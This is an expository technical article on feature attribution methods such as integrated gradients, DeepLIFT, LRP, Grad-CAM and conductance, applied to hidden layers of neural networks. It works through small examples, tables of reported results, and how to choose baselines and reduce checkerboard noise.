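# Cross-Validating Feature Attribution Methods at Intermediate Layers of Neural Networks

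## What attribution methods compute and what a hidden layer holds

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network. An attribution method takes a trained network, one input, and one number the network computes from that input (the target). It scores each part of the input by its contribution to the target. In an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels and the target is usually the score of a class, so the scores form a heatmap over the image. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the target may be the score of the next token.

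Researchers designed most attribution methods for inputs, but the same calculations work on a network's intermediate values, and the value being explained can also be intermediate. Methods often disagree about the same prediction, and for an ordinary network the correct attributions are unknown. Researchers therefore check the methods against each other and against the effects of directly changing the network's internal values.

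### The layers of a network

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the classic version for images. Each convolutional layer slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive responses and sets the rest to zero. Some layers also keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In the last few layers, each unit connects to every unit in the layer before. These layers produce one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

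A hidden unit's activation is its value on a given input. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map, and each cell of the grid is a spatial position that corresponds to a patch of the image. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network turns a 224 × 224 image into 96 channels of 55 × 55 positions, which can be viewed as 96 small images or as 3,025 vectors with 96 entries each. In a language model, a hidden layer holds one vector per token, and a position is a place in the text.

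Zeiler and Fergus projected strong activations back into pixels to see what each layer responds to. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. One layer 5 channel fired on images that seemed to have little in common, but the projection showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Deep activations are often closer than pixels to things people can name, which is a large part of the appeal of attributing to them.

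### Cutting the model in two

Moving an attribution method to a hidden layer takes one step. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, write the full model as

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

$f_{\text{pre}}$ serves as a preprocessing step, and the attribution method explains $f_{\text{explain}}$ with respect to the output $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ instead of the input $x$. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing, this is ordinary attribution to pixels. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers, only the classification head is left to explain.

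The formulas below use the same notation for every layer. The vector $u$ holds the values in the source layer, the layer that receives the attribution. At the input, $u = x$, and at a hidden layer, $u = f_{\text{pre}}(x)$. The function $F$ maps $u$ to the target, and the baseline $u'$ is the reference value that stands for "absent".

Attribution methods can also explain a hidden neuron instead of a class. The calculation is the same as if the network ended at that neuron. *Neuron Attribution*, a documentation page for the software library Captum, covers functions that do this. If a user selects a block of neurons, the target is their sum.

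### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial F / \partial u_i$, which measures how much the target would change under a tiny change in $u_i$. According to *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on network internals, the main limits of gradient attributions at internal neurons are that they are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and that they cannot directly provide causal explanations.

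The local approximation can miss an input's effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this saturation problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that relies on it attributes nothing to the input, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

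Gradient × activation multiplies the gradient by the value itself:

$$u_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}$$

For a linear function $F(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i$, gradient × input is exactly $w_i u_i$, the term that $u_i$ adds to the sum. It still gives zero on the saturated example. Multiplying by the input also implicitly sets a baseline of zero, so any feature with the value zero is treated as absent. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *SmoothGrad* with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball can never receive any attribution, however much the classifier depends on it.

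Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with noise. They moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart, and the partial derivatives still fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}(u + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

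SmoothGrad maps for an image classifier were judged to look best with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the signed average of the gradients estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the function. They also define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which is not the gradient of any smoothed function. The two versions share a name but can give quite different maps.

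### Integrated gradients, with a worked example

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{IG}_i = (u_i - u'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}\big(u' + \alpha (u - u')\big) \, d\alpha$$

In practice, one adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points on the straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions sum to $F(u) - F(u')$, the whole change in the target from its baseline value. This property is called completeness. On the saturated function, with baseline 0, IG attributes the full change of 1 to $x$.

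An example from Sarpong and Commey is the function $F(u_1, u_2) = u_1 u_2$ at the point (1, 1). The gradient there is $(u_2, u_1) = (1, 1)$, so gradient × activation gives each variable a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is 1. For IG with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where each partial derivative equals $\alpha$. Each variable gets $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1/2$, so the scores add up to 1, which matches the output.

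If the baseline is instead (1, 0), only the second variable changes along the path, and IG gives (0, 1), although the function and the point are the same. With the first baseline, IG assigns credit for switching on both variables together, while with the second it assigns credit for switching on $u_2$ when $u_1$ is already on.

Attributing to a hidden layer instead of the input requires choosing a baseline again. If we cut the saturated function after its ReLU, the hidden value is $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and the rest of the network computes $1 - h$. At $x = 2$, the hidden value is 0. The old baseline $x = 0$ corresponds to $h = 1$, and IG from there gives $h$ an attribution of $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$. With a hidden-layer baseline of $h = 0$, the attribution is 0. Both attributions satisfy completeness. Conductance, a variant of IG, scores hidden units along a path between inputs, so it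 doesn't need a separate baseline at the hidden layer.

### Rules that run backward through the network

DeepLIFT replaces gradients with slopes over finite steps. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the baseline input through the network and record every unit's reference activation. Each unit then has a difference from reference, $\Delta t = t - t^0$. If $C_{\Delta x \Delta t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that a lower unit $x$ accounts for, the multiplier between them is

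$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

Across a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. Across a nonlinearity such as ReLU, the method's Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the change in output divided by the change in input. Multipliers follow a chain rule, as derivatives do. The multiplier from an input to a target two layers up is the sum, over all units in the layer between, of the multiplier into each unit times the multiplier out of it. A single backward pass is therefore enough to compute the multipliers for a target.

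On the saturated function, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at $x = 2$, and the value leaving it goes from 1 to 0. The slope is therefore 1/2, while the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. Both weights around the ReLU are −1, so the multiplier for $x$ is also 1/2, and multiplying by $\Delta x = 2$ gives a contribution of 1. This agrees with IG and takes a fraction of the computation. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that compute the same function with different internal structures can receive different DeepLIFT attributions. The same holds for layer-wise relevance propagation.

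Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. In the basic rule from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes it down in proportion to what each lower unit $i$ fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

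Here $a_i$ is an activation and $w_{ik}$ a weight. The total relevance is the same at every layer. The rule breaks down when the denominator is near zero, and a common fix is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to it. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and later work has added many more rules. LRP and DeepLIFT both compute scores for hidden layers as they work back from the output to the input, so attributing to a hidden layer only requires stopping at that layer.

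These methods are not fully independent of one another. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which several of them coincide or approximate one another. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add), doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Gradient × activation, IG with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline and the basic LRP rule then all give the same numbers.

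### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM attributes to a hidden layer by design, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of a class logit $y^c$ with respect to each channel $A^k$ and average it over all $Z$ spatial positions. The result is one weight per channel, and the map is the weighted sum of channels with negative values removed:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

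The map has one value per position, so it no longer separates the channels. It is also coarse, 14 × 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image for display. They note that the target can be any differentiable activation, not only a class.

### Methods that change the input and watch

Occlusion needs no gradients, because it replaces a patch $p$ of the source layer with a reference value and records the drop in the target, $F(u) - F(u_{\setminus p})$. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across images and tracked two targets, the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the strongest layer 5 channel. The two targets gave different maps for the same photograph of a car. The channel responded most to text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel.

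RISE hides many regions at random and averages the results. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them into smooth masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, multiply the image by each mask and record the class probability. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M] \, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n) \, M_n(\lambda)$$

A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

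Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the target when the parts in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With $d$ parts in all, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

This is the average change from adding part $i$, over every order in which the parts can be added. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, too many for an image, so practical versions use sampling. Shapley values can differ from IG even with the same baseline. For $\min(u_1, u_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to $u_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

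### Which methods are complete

| Method | What the attributions sum to |
|---|---|
| Gradient | No fixed total |
| Gradient × activation | $F(u) - F(0)$ if $F$ is linear or a ReLU network without biases; otherwise no fixed total |
| SmoothGrad | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | $F(u) - F(u')$, up to numerical error |
| DeepLIFT | $F(u) - F(u')$ |
| LRP, basic rule | $F(u)$, which is complete if the target is zero at the baseline |
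| Grad-CAM | No fixed total |
| Occlusion | No fixed total |
| RISE | No fixed total |
| Shapley values | $F(u) - F(u')$ |

Completeness is useful when the size of the target matters, and it catches numerical mistakes, but it is weak evidence that a method divides the target correctly among the inputs. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately poor rule for a linear classifier, which divides the score in proportion to the absolute value of each input's term. The attributions add up to the correct total, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs whose terms have the opposite sign.

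### What counts as a learned concept

A network trained to identify dog breeds may also learn to represent concepts such as fur, grass or stripes in its hidden layers. Researchers extract these concepts in several forms.

The simplest feature in a hidden layer is a single unit or channel. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes network dissection, which tests whether a channel matches a named concept. The method thresholds the channel's activation map and measures its overlap with regions people have labelled, for example as "head". If the overlap over a whole dataset is high enough, the channel counts as a detector for that concept.

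A concept need not correspond to a single unit. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a linear combination of channels represented a concept better than one channel did. A concept activation vector is a direction defined by such a combination. To find one for stripes, researchers collect a layer's activations on images with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and take the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary. The strength of "stripes" in an activation vector $h$ is then $v \cdot h$. Testing with concept activation vectors measures whether moving along $v$ raises the score of a class such as zebra. Since the classifier is a separate model, it may pick up a correlation that the network never uses. Lee and colleagues report this objection to probes, which are similar classifiers that usually sort activations into several categories, but it also applies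 here.

Unlike both of these approaches, non-negative matrix factorisation doesn't require someone to name the concept and supply examples first. It stacks activation vectors from many images and positions into a matrix $A$, which has no negative entries after a ReLU, and approximates it as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices, $A \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a weighted combination of channels, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept at each position. Because no entries are negative, concepts can only add to one another, and they often correspond to recognisable parts of objects. A person still has to look at the resulting concepts and name them.

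A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels, and researchers use it mostly on language models. It is a second network that encodes the activation vector as $z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$. The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the layer. The rebuilt vector never exactly equals the original, so an explanation in terms of SAE features leaves out whatever the SAE does not capture.

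Each of these forms gives a number for a particular input, and that number can be either the target or the source of an attribution. It is used as a target to find which pixels, tokens or earlier activations produced the concept, and as a source to find how much the concept contributed to the output. In an early example of the second use, from Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers applied IG to neurons inside the language model BERT while it filled in missing words in factual sentences. They then suppressed or doubled the chosen neurons to see whether accuracy changed, a check related to ablation and patching.

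### Scoring an attribution without an answer key

The usual scores for image attributions, deletion and insertion, come from Petsiuk and colleagues. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, one adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

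Both scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Inserting pixels onto a blank canvas can create sharp-edged shapes that mislead the classifier, such as an oval patch that it takes for a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues, who give this example, therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

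The two scores also favor different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces a rival black-box method, varied the grid behind the map from coarse to fine on 1,000 ImageNet images. Finer, sharper maps did better on deletion, and coarser, more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Consistent with this, RISE, which produces smooth maps, leads on insertion, while the new method leads on deletion. The paper argues for deletion because it tests the model near the original image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. That argument is fair, but preferring deletion also benefits the paper's own method.

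Attribution methods need cross-validating because the right attributions are unknown. Human labels cannot supply them. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road is correct about the model but scores worse when compared with a box drawn around the car. Changing the input and measuring the effect on the output is also inconclusive, because the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an artefact of the altered image.

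They turned to axioms instead, and argued that IG was the only method of its type to satisfy a reasonable set. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of methods. The axioms still don't specify the baseline, and the product $u_1 u_2$ shows how much the attributions can depend on it. Part of the trouble is that "the contribution of this pixel" has no single meaning until someone specifies what counts as the pixel being absent.

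A network can be built to provide partial ground truth for attribution. Rao and colleagues cut the connections between some regions of an image and a class score, so any attribution to those regions is wrong. In an ordinary trained classifier, almost any part of the image can affect the score, so attributions generally can't be checked this way.

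## How attribution at a hidden layer differs from attribution at the input

Attribution uses the same formulas at a hidden layer as at the input, but the scores mean something different. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defined integrated gradients (IG) only for inputs. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this led to many competing ways of applying IG to internal units, and these methods need not satisfy the axioms that justified IG.

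### The early layers drop out

An attribution to a hidden layer takes the activations as given and explains how the later layers use them. Suppose a channel that detects grass is strongly active on a photograph of a sheep. Gradient × activation at that layer can show that the channel raised the score for "sheep". It can't show whether the channel responded to a meadow or a green jumper, because the early layers computed that response. Two images with identical activations at the hidden layer get identical attribution scores there, even if the images look different.

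Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, regard maps from every layer as reasonable and explain their differences by how far feature extraction has progressed. But adding scores from different layers makes no sense. With a complete method, each layer's scores already account for the whole change in the target, so a sum over two layers counts that change twice.

The middle layers can be the most informative. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, applied DeepLIFT to a network that outlines tumours in images of stained tissue. The input map showed mostly edges and noise. The map at the last convolutional layer covered the whole tumour, which added nothing to the outline the network had already drawn. In between, the first stage picked out individual cell nuclei, and the next two picked out structures that the nuclei form. (These maps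 come from a modified copy of the network, described below.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that attribution to internal layers begins to overlap with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. According to the survey, though, attribution alone is not enough to explain the internal computation.

### Coarse maps and hundreds of channels

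A ResNet, a common type of image classifier, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 56 × 56 grid in its first stage and a 7 × 7 grid in its fourth. Each cell corresponds to 4 × 4 pixels in the first grid and 32 × 32 in the second. Enlarging an attribution map from either grid to the size of the image makes it look smooth but adds no detail.

The overlay also assumes that whatever a cell responds to is at the same place in the image, which Herdt and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. Each cell draws on a region wider than the patch it sits over, so the evidence can lie some way outside the highlighted area. Maps for language models need no enlarging, since each hidden layer keeps one vector per token. But attention has already moved information between tokens, so a high score at the last token may depend on a word near the start.

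A colour image has three channels, while a hidden layer can have hundreds, which an attribution method has to combine to produce a single map. If one channel has two cells, both with activation 2, and the gradient of the class score is +1 in the left cell and −1 in the right, gradient × activation gives +2 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0, so its map is blank. LayerCAM, a variant that Cui and Fan describe, sets negative gradients to zero cell by cell and gives 2 and 0.

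When attributions are summed over channels, contributions of +5 and −5 in the same cell add up to 0, so the map shows no contribution there. Summing absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the sign. Summing over positions instead gives one score per channel and no map. A plain sum over channels or positions preserves the total, so a complete method stays complete, but a final ReLU, as in Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, does not preserve the total.

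### A zero activation is not a black image

Common baselines are a black image at the input and a vector of zeros at a hidden layer. The two usually differ, because a network's biases produce activations even when every pixel is zero. Cui and Fan fed an all-black image to DETR, an object detector, and it still produced bounding boxes and class scores.

For example, let $h = \text{ReLU}(x + 1)$ and $y = h$, with $x = 2$. The input baseline $x = 0$ gives $h = 1$, so $h$ rises from 1 to 3 and gets an attribution of 2. With a baseline of $h = 0$, the attribution is 3. The extra 1 comes from the bias and is the same for every input.

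The choice of baseline at a hidden layer varies. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the library's layer version of IG runs the baseline input through the network and starts from the resulting activations. *LAYA* (2025), a paper on networks that combine the outputs of several layers, starts from a hidden state of zeros. Gradient × activation also implicitly uses a baseline of zero, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on language models, replaces the activation with the difference between its values on two inputs.

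Arora and colleagues used both kinds of baseline to find the units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. When they had pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", they took the baseline activations from the other member of the pair. Units with the same activation on both phrases then get no credit, so the scores isolate what depends on grammatical number. When they had no pairs, they used a baseline of zero, which also gives units credit for contributions unrelated to number.

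Cui and Fan argue for choosing the baseline at the input and running it through the network to get the baseline at each hidden layer, since working backward from a chosen output to an image is almost impossible. Complete attributions then sum to the same total at every layer. Using zeros as the baseline at each layer would generally give different totals, because setting layer 2 to zero and setting layer 5 to zero generally produce different outputs. A layer of zeros may also be a state that no input produces. But choosing the baseline at the input doesn't make a black image the right choice, as the black ball example showed.

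### Important units with no location

A hidden unit's score doesn't show which pixels made the unit fire. In a convolutional layer, the unit's position roughly indicates where in the image those pixels are, but a unit in a fully connected layer has no spatial position. Identifying the pixels takes a further attribution step from the unit back to the input.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this by keeping only the part of the gradient that passes through the chosen unit $h_j$:

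$$A_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying $A_i$ by the pixel value $x_i$ gives a contribution map for that unit. By the chain rule, summing $A_i$ over all units in the layer gives the ordinary input gradient.

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) took a photograph that the classifier VGG16 labels "sports car", found the two most influential units in a middle layer, and traced each one back to pixels. The units were responding to a wheel and the side of the car. Leino and colleagues then kept the image and layer the same but changed the target to the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". The most influential unit now corresponded to the car's hard top, which distinguishes the two classes.

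### Conductance and internal influence

Conductance combines the two steps, scoring the unit and tracing it to the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as the part of an input's IG attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. If $f(x)$ is the target as a function of the input, the conductance of unit $h_j$ for input $i$ is

$$\text{Cond}_i^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

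where both derivatives are taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. One can picture a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit in the layer. Each row adds up to the IG attribution of that input, and each column adds up to the total conductance of that unit. The whole table adds up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so conductance is complete at every layer. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents a function that returns the column totals, with the baseline given as an input and 50 steps along the path by default. Captum also has a function for a single column, which shows where in the input one unit's contribution came from.

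Internal influence, from Leino and colleagues, averages the gradient at the hidden unit over a chosen distribution of inputs $P$:

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} \, P(x) \, dx$$

$P$ can be a single image, all the images of a class, or evenly spaced points on the line from a baseline to the image. With points on the line, the formula resembles IG but lacks the factor for how much the unit changed. Leino and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. One requires that in a linear model the influence of an input equals its coefficient. Another requires that the influence depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that $P$ covers.

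The missing factor can reverse the sign of the attribution. Let $h = -x$ and $y = h$, and move $x$ from 0 to 1. The output falls from 0 to −1. The conductance of $h$ is −1, while its internal influence is +1, because raising $h$ would raise $y$. Dhamdhere and colleagues give this example as a failure of internal influence. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so it need not be complete. They add that even in game theory, some accepted measures of a player's power are not complete. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who takes +1 to mean "this unit pushed the output up" will be wrong.

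Gradient × activation has the opposite problem, because it can overstate a unit's contribution. Let $h = x$ feed into $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$, with $x = 1.1$ and a baseline of 0. The output is 0.1 and so is the conductance, but gradient × activation gives 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues make this point with $x$ just below 1, but there the gradient is actually zero.)

### Two paths through the same layer

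Conductance and layer IG are both complete and both use gradients along a path, yet they can disagree. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 h_2$$

Let $x$ go from 0 to 2. The hidden activations go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and $y$ goes from 0 to 2.

For conductance, we follow the input. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2$, and the gradient with respect to $h_2$ is $h_1$. Nothing happens to $y$ until $x$ passes 1, so only the second half of the path counts:

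$$\text{Cond}^1 = \int_1^2 (x - 1) \, dx = 0.5, \qquad \text{Cond}^2 = \int_1^2 x \, dx = 1.5$$

For layer IG, we draw a straight line between the two activation vectors, so that $(h_1, h_2) = (2\alpha, \alpha)$:

$$\text{IG}_1 = 2 \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 1 \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1$$

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
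| Layer IG | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Internal influence along the input path | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The endpoints are the same, but the paths differ. As $x$ increases, the activations first move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), because $h_2$ is still off, and then move diagonally to (2, 1). No input produces any of the points strictly between the ends of the straight line, such as (1, 0.5). Layer IG therefore relies on gradients at activations that the early part of this network can't generate.

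Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is the only difference. Total conductance equals IG on the hidden layer along the curve that the activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. Because of this result, conductance can be calculated with much less computation. One multiplies the gradient at the unit by the change in its activation at each step and adds up the products, without computing the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Captum uses this shortcut. Shrikumar and colleagues call their version Neuron Integrated Gradients, but Captum uses that name for IG with a hidden unit as the target.

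Conductance's path stays on activations the network can reach, but this doesn't by itself make it better than layer IG, because those activations come from faded images, which are themselves unusual inputs. Conductance also depends on the early layers, so it doesn't isolate what the later layers do. Suppose we change the early part of the example so that $h_2 = x/2$. At $x = 2$ the activations are still (2, 1), and the rest of the network still multiplies them. Layer IG doesn't change, but the activations now move in a straight line, so conductance becomes 1 and 1. Layer IG is therefore better for finding out how the later layers use a given set of activations, and conductance is better for finding out how the output built up from the input. The two methods always agree if the later part is linear.

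Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply IG to internal units, but in their own experiments they move the activations directly between baseline and actual values.

### How the hidden-unit scores performed

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier and a sentiment classifier, using 100 inputs for each. They ablated filters one at a time, measured the drop in the model's score, and correlated these drops with each method's attribution scores.

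| Method | Correlation, image classifier | Correlation, sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation did best. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. That is fair, but the same similarity makes gradient × activation the better choice for predicting the effect of a single ablation. It also takes less compute. The negative correlation for internal influence is another instance of the sign problem, this time in a real network.

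Conductance did better than internal influence and gradient × activation at finding small sets of important filters. In the image classifier, ablating the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a few selected filters, using four sets of five ImageNet classes. With five filters, accuracy was 69% when they were selected by conductance, 57% by gradient × activation and 49% by internal influence. With 20 filters, the gap between the top two was smaller, at 88% for conductance and 84% for gradient × activation.

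These tests used the version of internal influence that follows a line from a baseline. Leino and colleagues were more interested in averaging influence over a whole class. This works at a hidden layer because a unit tends to respond to the same thing in every image, while the same pixel can show different things. They ranked the units in VGG16's first fully connected layer by influence and switched them off in order. A ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. For IG on pixels, the averaged ranking was clearly worse than the per-image one.

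Leino and colleagues then kept only the most influential units for a class and used the reduced network to detect that class. The share of chainsaw images detected rose from 14% with the full network to 71% with the reduced one, with no false positives. Choosing units by activation instead gave 21%. They tried many combinations of unit counts and reported the best, so the improvement is probably overstated, but the gap between influence and activation is large.

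DeepLIFT is a fast alternative to conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits and reset together the 10% of units that had changed most from the baseline. They compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, conductance, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and the gradient times the difference from baseline all had an average error of about 255. DeepLIFT's default settings, which use a different rule in the fully connected layers, reduced this to 146. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while conductance with 10 steps took 564.

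### Checkerboard noise

Gradients at the hidden layers of image classifiers often have a grid pattern that has nothing to do with the image. Much of it comes from convolutions with a stride of 2, which move the kernel two positions at a time to shrink the grid. Herdt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and the kernel

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

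The 2 × 2 kernel moves two pixels at a time, so its windows tile the image without overlapping, and each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the target is the sum of the outputs, the gradient at a pixel equals that weight. The bottom-right pixel of every 2 × 2 block therefore gets −1 and the other three get +1, even though the image is uniform.

With the 3 × 3 kernels that ResNets use for most of their downsampling, the windows overlap unevenly, so a position can fall in one, two or four of them. A 1 × 1 kernel with stride 2 is the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer, and that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain them. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces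 the pattern to the backward pass, which is a transposed convolution, an operation known to produce checkerboards in generated images.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, can also cause high-frequency noise in gradients, as strided convolutions do. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in the gradients after max-pooling, and much less high-frequency noise when average-pooling replaced it.

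### Three repairs

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways of removing the noise from strided convolutions. All three leave the first strided convolution unchanged, because the source layer is always deeper.

The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution, a bilinear downsampling step that averages neighbouring values, and another 3 × 3 convolution. Herdt and colleagues train each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output while keeping the rest of the network frozen.

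The backward hook changes only the gradient, not the network's predictions. It takes the gradient that a strided convolution would pass back, makes four copies shifted by zero or one position along each spatial axis, and averages them. In the 2 × 2 example, every pixel would get $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, and the checkerboard would disappear.

The forward hook applies the same shifts to the layer's input, runs the convolution four times and averages the outputs. This makes the gradient smooth without further changes, but the hook also changes what the network computes. ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3% with the forward hook and to 73.1% with the surrogate. ResNet50 lost about 3 points with the forward hook and 0.1 with the surrogate.

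Herdt and colleagues measured noise using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. For DeepLIFT, the surrogate reduced total variation by 10.5% on average, the backward hook by 13.9% and the forward hook by 17.2%. The reductions were larger for the plain gradient and slightly smaller for IG.

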